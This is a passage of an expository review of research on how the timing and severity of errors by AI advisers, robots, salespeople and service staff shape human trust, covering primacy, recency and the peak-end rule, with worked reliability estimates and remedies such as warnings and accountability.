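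Freel and colleagues also compared individual groups, with a strict correction for the number of comparisons. All the significant differences came from the military scenario and involved the group that saw a severe error last. That group trusted the AI less than the groups that saw a mild error, wherever it came, and less than those that saw no error. They reported no significant difference between that group and the military group that saw a severe error first, so the comparisons don't show that a severe error reduces trust more at the end than at the beginning.

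A severe final error also lowered trust in the social media scenario, by 0.55 compared with no error, though this was not significant after the correction. The researchers tested directly for a difference between the two scenarios in the pattern of severity and timing, and found no sign of one (*p* = .58). The results therefore do not establish that timing matters only when the stakes are high.

Participants' comments suggest why an early error may do less damage. One person in the social media scenario described a classifier that got the first image wrong as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But in the military scenario, some people thought that a long run of correct answers could not make up for a severe error at the start. One participant said the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". These participants were focusing on the peak, but they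 may also have been reasoning sensibly about risk, especially since several of the trust questions were about caution and possible harm.

However, Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning. If severe errors do more damage early in some settings and late in others, extra weight on the last moment can't fully explain how they affect trust.

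### Twenty-six weeks of sales

The peak-end rule has more scope in records of job performance, because each week can be better or worse by any amount. Reb and Cropanzano (2007), in *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, asked 64 business students to act as supervisors and rate imaginary salespeople from their weekly sales over half a year. They repeatedly told the students to rate past performance and had them make a separate recommendation about promotion. Ratings ran from −100 to 100. The table shows the average rating for each sales pattern, across salespeople with the same average sales.

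| Pattern of weekly sales | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Rising | 25.05 |
| Falling, then rising | 12.19 |
| Flat | 2.14 |
| Rising, then falling | −1.25 |
| Falling | −16.98 |

Since the students were rating past results, the 42-point gap between their ratings of rising and falling sales was an error. In several cases, a salesperson whose sales rose got as good a rating as one whose sales fell, despite bringing in $46,800 less over the half-year. The students had all 26 figures in front of them, in a table or a graph, so neither forgetting nor boredom during a long sequence can easily explain this.

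Reb and Cropanzano expected salespeople whose sales rose and then fell to be rated lower than those with flat sales, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that the high point in the middle may have raised the ratings, as the peak-end rule would imply. However, apart from random variation, sales in the steadily falling records started about as high as sales in the rising-then-falling records peaked, and both patterns ended about equally low. Under the peak-end rule, the two patterns should therefore have received similar ratings, but their ratings differed by nearly 16 points.

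The same problem arises for the two patterns that ended well. Steadily rising sales and sales that fell and then rose had roughly the same best week, worst week and last week, but their ratings differed by about 13 points, so the middle of the record must have influenced the students. A gradual recency effect correctly predicts the order of all five patterns, and so does a preference for upward trends combined with extra weight on later weeks.

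Average sales explained 58% of the variation in ratings, while the pattern explained only 5%. This isn't further evidence against the peak-end rule, because the researchers raised a salesperson's average by adding the same amount to every week, including the best, worst and last. An observer who looked only at those weeks would also have responded strongly to the average.

Salespeople with high average sales scored 146 points above those with low average sales when the figures were shown in a table, but only 77 points above when they were shown in a graph. The graph also increased the average rating for a steady rise from about 17 to 33, but did not make a steady fall look any worse.

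### Extreme weeks and changing ability

In a follow-up, *Understanding Performance Ratings*, Reb and Greguras (2010) had 54 students in Singapore rate similar records with much larger random swings from week to week. Larger swings create more extreme weeks, both good and bad, without changing the average. If the worst weeks dominate people's judgement, salespeople with large swings should get lower ratings. They did, averaging 3.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.06 for those with small swings. In the 2007 experiment, the swings were smaller and made no difference to ratings.

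But judging by the reported averages, nearly all of this drop came from salespeople with rising sales, who scored 5.13 when the swings were small and 4.25 when they were large. The corresponding scores were about 3.69 and 3.66 for those with flat sales, and 3.36 and 3.37 for those with falling sales. A really bad week therefore did little to lower the rating of someone with flat sales, unless a really good week made up for it. The drop more likely occurred because large swings hid the improvement that the students would otherwise have rewarded.

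The students also rated the salespeople's ability, and their ratings showed the opposite of the primacy that Jones and colleagues found in 1968. They thought that salespeople with rising sales had more ability (4.57) than those with flat (3.69) or falling sales (3.63). The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the students did not seem to take falling sales as a sign of low ability, but they did think that salespeople with falling sales had made less effort. Improvement may have counted for so much because people can plausibly learn to sell better over six months.

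In a second study, with experienced managers, Reb and Greguras found that average performance had more influence when the rating was for administrative decisions, such as pay, while the trend and swings in performance had more influence when the rating was meant to help the employee develop. The managers seem to have adjusted what they looked for to suit the purpose of the rating, rather than applying a fixed rule about peaks and endings.

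### Bad service at the end

Research on customers has tested whether the timing of good and bad moments matters in the same way. The earlier example of hotel stays comes from Garnefeld and Steinhoff (2013), in *Primacy versus Recency Effects in Extended Service Encounters*. Later researchers agree that this study found a recency effect for bad events, but disagree about what it found for good ones. Luebbers and colleagues report that it found a primacy effect, while Blečić and Kuester (2024), in *Which Moments Matter Most?*, report that it found no effect of timing.

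Blečić and Kuester tested this with descriptions of a restaurant meal in which a waiter was either very rude or very friendly at the beginning, middle or end. The 302 participants did an unrelated task before giving their ratings. Intention to return averaged 4.12 when the waiter was rude at the beginning and 3.44 when the rudeness came at the end. Satisfaction and willingness to recommend the restaurant fell by similar amounts. The pattern was the same with 575 people who read about a first-aid instructor giving a rude answer.

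The timing of friendliness had no consistent effect. A waiter's friendliness made people more likely to return if it came at the beginning, but an instructor's politeness made people more satisfied if it came at the end. Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Late failures also affected the robot's ratings more than late successes did, so endings may have extra influence mainly when they are bad.

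The incidents in the middle directly test the effect of the peak. A rude waiter halfway through the meal was presumably the worst moment of the evening, but the meal still ended normally. If the worst moment had a large influence of its own, ratings should have been clearly lower than for a meal with no incident. Blečić and Kuester report no difference, although they provide the figures only on request. With about 43 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

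In a further experiment, 391 people first recalled an event over which they had either complete control or none. Those who recalled being in control were less willing to recommend the first-aid course if the instructor was rude at the end rather than at the beginning (3.58 versus 4.12). Those who recalled having no control showed no such difference. Blečić and Kuester suggest that people who feel in control dislike a late incident because it leaves them no chance to put things right. That explanation fits customers better than people who only watch an agent work.

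### How much of the rule applies to reliability

There is fairly good evidence that people give extra weight to the end of a track record when the end is bad, but an ordinary recency effect would explain that equally well. The evidence for extra weight on the peak is weaker. People trusted the image classifier less after a severe error than after a mild one, even when correct answers followed. Their lower trust is often a sensible response to risk, and it is a reason to record how serious each failure was. But this finding doesn't show that people ignore everything between the worst moment and the last, and the ratings of salespeople suggest that they don't.

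In a stronger test, researchers would show people either one or two severe errors, followed by the same run of successes, and ask how often the agent had been right and whether they would rely on it. Equal ratings for one and two errors would support the rule. Researchers could also adapt the cold-water experiment by adding a mild error to the end of a record that had finished with a severe one. If people then thought the agent had been right more often, despite the extra error, they would be making the same mistake as the students who chose the longer trial.

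## Early and late errors by an adviser in use

In most of the experiments described so far, observers only had to give an opinion. The students who rated salespeople, for example, never had to decide whether to rely on one. Someone who uses an adviser has to decide repeatedly whether to follow its advice, and if they follow wrong advice, they are wrong too. The decision can also determine what the user sees next. Someone who stops asking a colleague for directions won't find out that the colleague's later directions would have been right.

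### An early error can cut off later evidence

In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell used this effect on later evidence to explain several biases in how people judge one another. People are more likely to keep meeting someone they have a good impression of. Further meetings therefore tend to correct a mistaken good impression, while a mistaken bad impression prevents the meetings that could have corrected it.

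The observer described earlier, who gave up on any agent that failed its first two tasks, favoured worsening records for this reason. A single error can be enough to make a user give up on an adviser. Suppose an adviser gets one of ten answers wrong. A user estimates its reliability with the beta formula, consults it as long as the estimate is at least 0.50, and learns whether an answer was right only by asking for it.

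| Position of the error | Answers the user sees | Estimate if the user can leave | Estimate if the user must see all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Last | 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The early error leaves the estimate 0.50 lower only because the user never saw the nine correct answers.

The same thing happens when errors come at random. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time. The user leaves as soon as the wrong answers outnumber the right ones. Let *x* be the chance that this ever happens, starting from an equal number of each. Either the next answer is wrong, with probability 0.3, and the user leaves at once. Or it is right, with probability 0.7, and the count must first fall back to equal and then fall once more, each with chance *x*. So

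*x* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*²,

and the relevant solution is 3/7, or about 43%. Most of these users leave after the very first answer. The other 57% stay, and their estimates settle at the correct value of 0.70. Averaged over everyone, the estimate settles at only about 0.55, although nobody has miscounted anything.

For an adviser that is right only 30% of the time, the equation becomes *x* = 0.7 + 0.3*x*², and the relevant solution is 1. Every user therefore leaves eventually, and a lucky start only delays this. Bad luck, by contrast, can make users leave a good adviser permanently.

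A user who will need advice a hundred times is hasty to leave after one error, because a few more tries would reveal a lot about the adviser at little risk. A more patient user is less likely to abandon a good adviser but still might, since any fixed number of tries can go badly by chance.

Denrell adds that a bad first impression is more likely to change when people encounter each other often. An office worker, for example, keeps seeing the person at the next desk even after a bad first impression. If early errors have lasting effects because users avoid the adviser, those effects should occur mainly in users who are free to stop using it. Any lasting effects on people who see every outcome must come from how they weight or remember what they saw.

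The argument assumes that people learn about an adviser by using it, but sometimes they learn more by not trusting it. Suppose a program reads a scan and reports that the patient is healthy, but it has missed a tumour. A doctor who trusts the program orders no further tests and may not learn of the error for years, while a doctor who distrusts it orders the tests and finds out. In this case, a good first impression keeps the doctor from finding the errors that would correct it, so an early run of successes could have a lasting effect even if the doctor weighs early and late results equally.

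### Forty insects, with the errors first or last

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the effect of early errors on people who had no option to abandon the adviser. The 111 participants in the analysis each saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with names supposedly given by an AI, of which 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Highlighting showed which parts of each photograph had supposedly led to the name. About half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it. Half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

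Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. At the end, they filled in a longer trust questionnaire and estimated how often the AI had been right. They were not shown which names were correct, so they had to rely on the highlighting and what they knew about insects.

Order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the AI more than the experts did overall and overestimated its accuracy in both orders. Nourani and colleagues call this over-reliance, although participants only rated the names and never had to act on them. Experts who saw the errors first reported much less trust, averaged over the eight ratings, than the other experts. The reported statistics imply a large effect, with the interaction between expertise and order accounting for about 20% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

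However, an average over the whole session is a poor test of an order effect. The table shows the estimates of an observer who recognises every error and applies the beta formula.

| Order | After 5 names | After 20 | After 40 | Average of all eight estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names first | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Wrong names first | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

This observer's final estimate doesn't depend on the order of the names, but the average estimate is much higher when the good names come first, because they then raise the estimate for most of the session. Experts who weighted every name equally would therefore also have produced the main result.

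The experts' final estimates of accuracy are better evidence. Experts who saw the correct names first gave the AI higher estimates than those who saw the wrong ones first. The AI had been right 47.5% of the time for everyone, so this difference was a primacy effect and an error. Avoidance can't explain it, because everyone reviewed all 40 names. The final trust questionnaire gave a less certain result. The overall effect of order was just short of significance (*p* = .055) and did not differ significantly between experts and novices (*p* = .149).

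The experts' ratings also fell a lot when the errors came last but rose only slightly when the errors came first. One participant who saw the errors first noticed that the AI had improved but wrote that its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". This pattern can arise when people count errors more heavily than successes, as a later example shows, so it does not establish that early errors make people ignore later successes.

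### A bad first impression and better decisions

In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) had participants use what an AI told them to check whether kitchen staff were following the kitchen's rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The AI searched 30 cooking videos for the action, object and place they entered. It recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

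Each participant checked nine rules. Four involved things the AI recognised well, four involved things it recognised badly, and one tested whether the participant was paying attention. Participants saw either the AI's strengths or its weaknesses first. Half also saw explanations, including the video segments the AI had used and its confidence in what it had detected. The analysis included 110 students.

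Participants who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the remaining variation in each. These participants also reported using the explanations less, so they probably checked the videos more carefully themselves.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that the people who saw the AI's strengths first understood better what it could do. But a generally higher opinion of the AI would also make their estimates for its strengths more accurate, even if they knew no better which things it recognised well. A higher opinion alone should also have made them overestimate its performance on the weaknesses, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on those. They suspect that participants missed many of the AI's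 errors because a video the search had wrongly left out was harder to notice than one it had wrongly included.

Participants in this experiment partly controlled what they saw, since they chose their own searches and which videos to open. If seeing the AI's weaknesses early had discouraged them from using it, they might have searched less, but the order made no significant difference to the number of searches per rule. However, they had to finish all nine rules and had been given the AI to do so. Outside an experiment, they could have stopped using it.

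The explanations did not significantly reduce mistakes or change how order affected them. They made people more confident when predicting which video frames the AI would match to a search, but these predictions were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

### One large error, early or late

In practice, errors usually come as occasional bad mistakes by a generally good adviser, not in a long block. Kim, Yang and Zhang, in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), ran two experiments on how a substantial error by a predictive algorithm affects people's reliance on it. Reliance fell substantially and stayed lower when the error came soon after people started using the algorithm, but fell less and soon recovered when the error came after long use.

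Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found a similar difference between early and late errors in their immediate effect, but not in how long the effect lasted. In their experiment, 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

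An observer who weights all outcomes equally should also react more strongly to an early error. Suppose an algorithm gets one of the 14 cases wrong. With the beta formula, an error on the third case lowers its estimated reliability from 0.75 to 0.60, while an error on the twelfth lowers it from 0.92 to 0.86. The immediate drop is about twice as large for the early error, but the estimate after all 14 cases is 0.88 either way. Equal weighting can therefore explain the results of Kahr and colleagues without any bias towards early outcomes. The lasting drop that Kim and colleagues found is harder to explain this way. It could come from a primacy effect in people's opinion of the algorithm, or from avoidance if those who stopped relying on it also stopped checking its performance.

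In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, an Indiana University summary of research on the same question, describes this control as letting users adjust how much they depend on the recommendations.

This may matter because an all-or-nothing choice can magnify a small difference of opinion, as in the earlier example of two sources. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should ignore an algorithm they judge 55% reliable but always follow one they judge 65% reliable. If they could blend the algorithm's prediction with their own, they might instead give it weights of 45% and 55%, so the same difference of opinion would change their reliance much less. Users who still give the algorithm some weight also have a reason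 to keep looking at its predictions, so they will notice if it does well. People may also mind an error less when they feel in control.

These results seem to conflict with the lower ratings that a robot and an image classifier received after serious failures at the end, but the researchers took their measurements at different times. Someone who gives a final judgement soon after a late error has had no chance to see the adviser recover. Researchers who measure repeatedly during a session have more chances to detect the damage from an early error, because more measurements come after it. The same users could show a larger immediate drop after an early error and a lower final rating after a late one.

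### Trust after each outcome

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know how each outcome changes trust. In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues asked 21 people to play quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty, and the participant decided whether to pass or examine it. Participants then saw the glass's actual condition whatever they had decided, so they could learn how reliable the light was without following it. They then rated their trust in the light from 1 to 7.

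Each person used each of four warning systems for 30 glasses. The first system was always right, and the others, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. By the last five glasses, average trust in the four systems followed their accuracy closely. Trust fell more after failures than it rose after the same number of successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust dropped by an average of 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two in a row and 0.58 after three. Four successes in a row raised trust by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing.

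An observer who weights successes and failures equally will still react more to failures if the adviser is usually right, although the usual conclusion is that people weight failures more heavily. If the beta formula gives an estimate of *E* after *n* tasks, the next success raises it by (1 − *E*)/(*n* + 3) and the next failure lowers it by *E*/(*n* + 3). After eight successes and two failures, *E* is 0.75, so a success raises the estimate by 0.019 and a failure lowers it by 0.058. The failure has three times the effect because it is further from what the observer expected. Since all the warning systems were right at least 70% of the time, this probably explains some of the asymmetry that Yu and colleagues found.

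Counting doesn't explain the large effect of a third failure in a row, since each further failure should then matter slightly less. The participants may have suspected that the system had broken down, which would be a good reason to lower their trust sharply. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because randomly placed errors would produce, on average, only about 20 runs of three failures in the whole experiment.

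Failures lowered trust less as participants gained experience with a system, which Yu and colleagues call the "inertia of trust". A counter's estimates also change less with each new outcome as the record grows, so inertia is not necessarily a primacy effect. The effect of successes grew over roughly the first nine glasses, was greatest between about the tenth and eighteenth, and then declined. These boundaries are approximate because the study had few participants and the curves were smoothed over ten glasses.

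### Why heavier failures need not create an order effect

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) model trust as a beta distribution that is updated after every outcome. In the model, trust at each moment depends on trust at the moment before, failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust eventually stabilizes when someone keeps using the same system.

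In a simple model with these properties, each success adds *a* to one total and each failure adds *b* to another. If the observer starts with 1 in each total, trust after *s* successes and *f* failures is

*T* = (1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*).

Failures matter more when *b* is larger than *a*. But the formula contains only the numbers of successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final result. The table shows this for *a* = 1 and *b* = 3.

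| Record | Trust after ten tasks | Trust after twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten successes, then ten failures | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Ten failures, then ten successes | 0.03 | 0.26 |

This observer loses 0.66 of trust during ten late failures but gains only 0.23 during ten late successes. Both records end with the same rating, so the smaller gain does not show that a bad start permanently damaged trust. The experts who judged the insect names also showed a large fall in one order and a small rise in the other. That pattern alone is therefore not evidence of primacy, but the difference between their final estimates of accuracy is.

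Weighting failures more heavily than successes produces an order effect if an outcome's influence also depends on its position, as it can when the trust scale has limits. Suppose trust starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each success adds one point while each failure subtracts three. Without limits, eight successes and two failures would always give 7. With limits, eight successes first raise trust to 10, where it stays until the two failures lower it to 4. If the failures come first, trust drops to 0 and then climbs to 8. The limits erase some of the effect of the early outcomes, so this observer shows recency.

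Forgetting has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues describe an early experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after every trial. Lee and Moray modelled each rating using the previous rating, the plant's output and any pump faults. If only part of the previous trust carries over each time, old outcomes gradually lose their influence, as in geometric discounting.

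### When following bad advice makes it look worse

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a failure lowers trust more when the user suffers from it. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and later identified which picture in each pair they had seen. In each of 40 trials, a participant chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. After every trial, participants marked their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

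Failures again changed trust more than successes did. A failure also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. People therefore seem to judge an aid partly by how it affected their own answers, as well as by whether it was right.

Weighting errors by their consequences is a mistake when estimating how often an adviser is right, and it could also create an order effect. Suppose a cautious user ignores a new adviser at first and starts to follow it after several correct answers. An early error then has no consequences for the user, but a late error leads to a wrong decision and reduces trust more. The result is recency, even if the user gives no extra weight to late outcomes because they are late. A user who trusts the adviser from the start and becomes cautious later would show primacy.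 To distinguish these effects from a bias based on an outcome's position in the sequence, researchers could require participants to follow the advice on some randomly chosen tasks and ignore it on others.

### Users who update in different ways

Among the experts who saw wrong insect names first, average trust rose slightly as the AI improved, but their individual accounts varied. When Nourani and colleagues asked the 27 people in this group how their trust had changed, 8 said it had increased, 5 said it had decreased, and 11 said they had never trusted the AI.

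The people whose trust fell as the AI's answers got better resemble the users of the soil-testing aid, who also trusted it less as it improved. Some may not have noticed the improvement, while others may have noticed it but taken each remaining error as confirmation of what they already believed. One expert wrote that as the test continued, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate ..."

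People who see the same outcomes can therefore differ in both the strength and the direction of their reactions. A model fitted to the average may predict a gradual rise in trust that few people experienced. In the other group of experts, where the AI got worse, 21 of 28 said their trust had fallen, so the average described most of them well.

Knowledge also helps a person recognise errors. An error can affect an expert's trust as soon as it appears, but a novice who mistakes it for a correct answer may raise their opinion of the AI. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might show the same order effect as experts if they could recognise the errors. An experiment could test this by telling half of the novices, after each name the AI gives, whether it was right.

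### Whether users of conversational AI track accuracy at all

Errors are especially hard to recognise when an adviser can argue for its answer. In the four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people without feedback relied on a language model about as much when it was always wrong as when it was not. The experiments also show where people miss the evidence about accuracy.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each of their first four conversations with the model. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of the students when it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% when it had been right in half of them, and 61% when it had been wrong in all of them.

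The second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. In the students' first conversation, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 88% when it was arguing for the truth and 54% when it was arguing for a falsehood. They resisted false claims more often than true ones, but they didn't become more sceptical of the model. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

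Ratings reflected the difference between the models more than reliance did. Students without feedback still thought that the always-right model had said fewer incorrect things than the other two. Students with feedback rated the always-wrong model at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still followed its advice on the final question. They had felt very unsure about that question, so they may have thought that bad advice was better than none. The 21% given earlier came from the third experiment, whose final questions were ones that people had answered correctly and confidently.

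The fourth experiment compared models with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Models persuaded people in 83% of first disagreements, before the advisers had any record, and human advisers did so in 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. But when the comparison matched how often the adviser was arguing for the truth, persuasion by models rose from 74% at first to 90% after four correct answers, which suggests that trust can also be gained. Persuasion by humans hardly changed. Still, when trust starts this high, early successes have little room to raise it, as on the limited scale above.

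People can respond to accuracy without feedback from an experimenter if the errors are visible. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of them. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. Someone who knows what a diagram should look like can compare it with the result, but errors are much harder to notice for someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer.

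None of these experiments shows whether early errors by a conversational AI matter more than late ones. In the first and fourth experiments, the models that were right half the time made their two errors at random positions among the first four conversations, so some participants saw both errors first and others saw both last. But only about 20 of the 121 people who talked to such a model would have seen each of these orders, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

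Everyone in those experiments also had to complete all five conversations. Outside an experiment, a user who notices an assistant's early mistake can switch to another assistant and may never see the first one do better, as in Denrell's argument. A user who doesn't notice the mistake doesn't have that reason to switch.

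## Ways to reduce the effects of order

A better way of weighing an adviser's answers can't help a user who has stopped consulting it. For people who see the whole record, researchers have tried remedies such as warning them about first impressions or interrupting them halfway through. Most of these are meant to reduce primacy, and some overcorrect and produce recency.

### Warnings about first impressions

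In 1957, Luchins tried warnings with the two passages that described the same person, one as introverted and the other as extraverted. According to Smith, Luchins told readers that people tend to keep their first opinion of someone even when that person's later actions contradict it. The readers discussed this, and Luchins asked them to suspend judgement until they had read everything. Some got the warning at the start and others between the two passages. Another group solved simple arithmetic problems between the passages instead.

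Both interruptions, the warning and the arithmetic, weakened primacy. But Luchins used no inferential statistics, so the differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear how far the judgements moved, because Smith says in one place that the interruptions reduced primacy and in another that they eliminated it and shifted judgements towards recency.

Greenlees, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Warnings given to observers can eliminate order effects*, tested warnings on 146 qualified soccer coaches. The coaches watched a control player and then a target player, each making eight passes. The target player either got worse or improved. One group received no warning about order effects. The others received one before any footage, before the target player's clips, or after the clips and just before the rating. Coaches without a warning showed primacy, and so did those who received it just before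 the rating. Coaches who received it before watching the target player showed no order effect.

This suggests that a warning changes how people watch but doesn't help them correct an opinion they have already formed. A coach who hears about primacy at the end may not know how much to adjust the rating, or may not remember the late clips well enough to reconsider them. That the late warning failed also makes it less likely that the other coaches were just giving the researchers the result they wanted, because the coaches warned late could have done the same.

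If the groups were equal in size, only about 18 coaches saw each order in each group. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation, so the early warnings may not have removed primacy completely. The experiment also doesn't show how a warning about first impressions would affect observers who already give late outcomes too much weight.

### Having to justify a judgement

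In 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people judging a murder case showed no primacy effect if they expected to have to justify their views. They also remembered the evidence better. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's research, the benefit depended on people knowing, before they saw the evidence, that they were accountable.

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) found that the timing of accountability mattered in the same way, though it did not study order effects. Participants saw a person's answers to 16 personality questions and predicted that person's answers to 16 more. Their predictions were more accurate if they knew from the start that they would have to justify their responses than if they found out after seeing the answers or remained anonymous.

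The audience for the justification also matters. Psych Safety describes another of Tetlock's 1983 studies, in which people thought in more complex ways when they didn't know their audience's political views. When they did know, they shifted their stated positions towards those views and thought no more carefully than before. If a head coach obviously likes a player, a scout who has to justify a rating to that coach may just agree.

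Smith also reviews two experiments on auditing. Kennedy told participants that they might have to explain their judgements at a conference, and Cushing and Ahlawat asked auditors to write to a senior partner with their reasons. Order effects disappeared in both experiments. Kennedy's less experienced auditors showed recency when they were not held accountable, so accountability may reduce both primacy and recency. That would make sense if it leads people to consider all the evidence more carefully.

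Smith's own experiment on accountability is inconclusive. In it, 100 frisbee players gave a final judgement of the player in the usual clips. Half imagined they were selecting players for a club and wrote a paragraph to support their ratings, which Smith told them would go to the players as feedback. Primacy appeared in the ratings of overall ability, disc control and speed of thought, and accountability made no significant difference to any of them. But the supposedly accountable group did not report significantly more effort than the other group (the difference was 0.10 points on a ten-point scale), perhaps because they knew nobody would challenge them in person.

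Smith then regrouped the players by how hard they said they had tried, and found primacy regardless of effort. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't reduce primacy, because even the low-effort group rated its effort at 7.16 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.92 for the high-effort group.

### A break in the middle

Smith's experiment with a 60-second break halfway through the clips had 150 players. The table shows how much higher they rated the worsening record than the improving one, after subtracting each person's rating of the control player. Positive numbers indicate primacy and negative ones recency.

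| Rating | No break | Break with nothing to do | Break spent planning a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | 0.72 | 0.04 | −1.20 |
| Disc control | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.44 |
| Speed of thought | 0.24 | 0.20 | −1.04 |

The planning task produced significant recency in all three ratings. The evidence that an empty break removes primacy is much weaker. For overall ability, Smith's statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.67 on the difference of 0.04, so primacy after an empty break could have been almost as strong as with no break. The players who had no break were also the control group in the accountability experiment, so the two experiments don't provide independent evidence of primacy.

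A task in the middle can remove an order effect, though it sometimes causes recency. In experiments by Hoch in 1984, people thought of reasons for and against something, such as buying a video recorder, and then estimated how likely it was. The side they considered first had more influence on their estimates. When they spent three minutes comparing beers before moving on to the other side, there was no order effect.

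### Why a remedy for primacy can produce recency

Most of these remedies shift weight from early outcomes to late ones rather than making people weight all outcomes equally, so the result depends on the size of the shift and on the observer's initial weighting. Suppose one agent succeeds at nine of its first ten tasks and three of its last ten, and another does the reverse. Both succeed at twelve of twenty, but an observer who gives more weight to early outcomes will rate the first agent as more reliable. A remedy that shifts too much weight to late outcomes will make that observer favor the second agent instead.

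| Weight on the first half | Rating of the worsening record | Rating of the improving record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.66 |

If an observer gives 60% of the weight to the first half of a sequence, a remedy that moves ten percentage points to the second half removes the primacy effect. Moving twenty points replaces it with an equally large recency effect. If the observer already weights the two halves equally, moving even ten points creates a recency effect.

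Replacing a single final judgement with ratings after each clip had a similar effect in Smith's experiment with 160 players. Among players who enjoyed thinking, the worsening record had an advantage of 1.11 points with a final judgement, a primacy effect, and 0.50 with ratings after each clip, which was no longer significant. Among those who enjoyed it less, the worsening record had a non-significant advantage of 0.30 with a final judgement, but the improving record had a significant advantage of 0.73 with ratings after each clip, a recency effect. Each figure compares only about 20 people with another 20.

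Smith explains the effect of the planning task in a similar way. Players with nothing to do during the break could think over the first four clips, while those planning a defence could not, so the early clips influenced their final rating less. A coach who takes a phone call halfway through a trial may likewise judge a player too harshly if the player tires afterwards.

### Rating each performance separately

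Luebbers and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each part of an interaction and then averaging the ratings. In their robot experiment, these averages were similar in every order.

Asking observers to rate only the latest performance each time lets the researcher combine the ratings and give each one the same weight. Observers who instead revise an overall rating decide for themselves how much weight the earlier performances keep.

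Averaging a series of overall ratings would be a mistake because it gives extra weight to early performances. If an observer's overall rating is always the plain average of all performances so far, the first of six performances affects all six ratings and the last affects only one. In the average of those ratings, the first performance has 41% of the weight and the last has 3%, so the researcher would find strong primacy in an observer who had none.

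Averaging separate ratings gives the researcher a fairer figure but doesn't change what the observer believes. The people who saw the robot get worse had rated each video separately and still gave it a low rating at the end. So an employer who uses this method has to base the decision on the average rather than the supervisor's overall impression. The individual ratings may also affect one another, since a mediocre performance can look worse after an excellent one.

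Luebbers and colleagues warn that frequent questionnaires can bore or tire people. They also suggest leaving more time between major events to reduce memory biases. Longer gaps may not reduce recency effects, since Rottman and Zhang found a recency effect when episodes were a day apart but not when they were seconds apart.

### Tallies and rates for separate periods

A written tally of an agent's successes should prevent errors in remembering the total, but it might not stop people from favouring one order when they rate ability or trust. None of the experiments on warnings, accountability or breaks tested this by giving a tally to only some observers. The students who rated salespeople could see every week's sales and still favoured rising sales, which gives some reason to doubt that a tally would remove the effect of order. However, the total is harder to see in 26 separate figures than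 in a tally.

A success rate should come with the number of tasks. An agent with a 60% success rate may have succeeded at 12 of 20 tasks or 120 of 200. If its reliability is constant, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78% for 20 tasks and 53% to 67% for 200.

A total hides any change over time, even when it is reported with the number of tasks. Rates for separate periods show such changes, but they can also make a chance difference look important. The table shows the earlier pair of records, with estimates from the beta formula.

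| | Worsening record | Improving record |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty tasks | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| First ten tasks | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Last ten tasks | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chance of success on the next task if reliability is constant | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Chance of success on the next task if reliability changed after the tenth | 0.33 | 0.83 |

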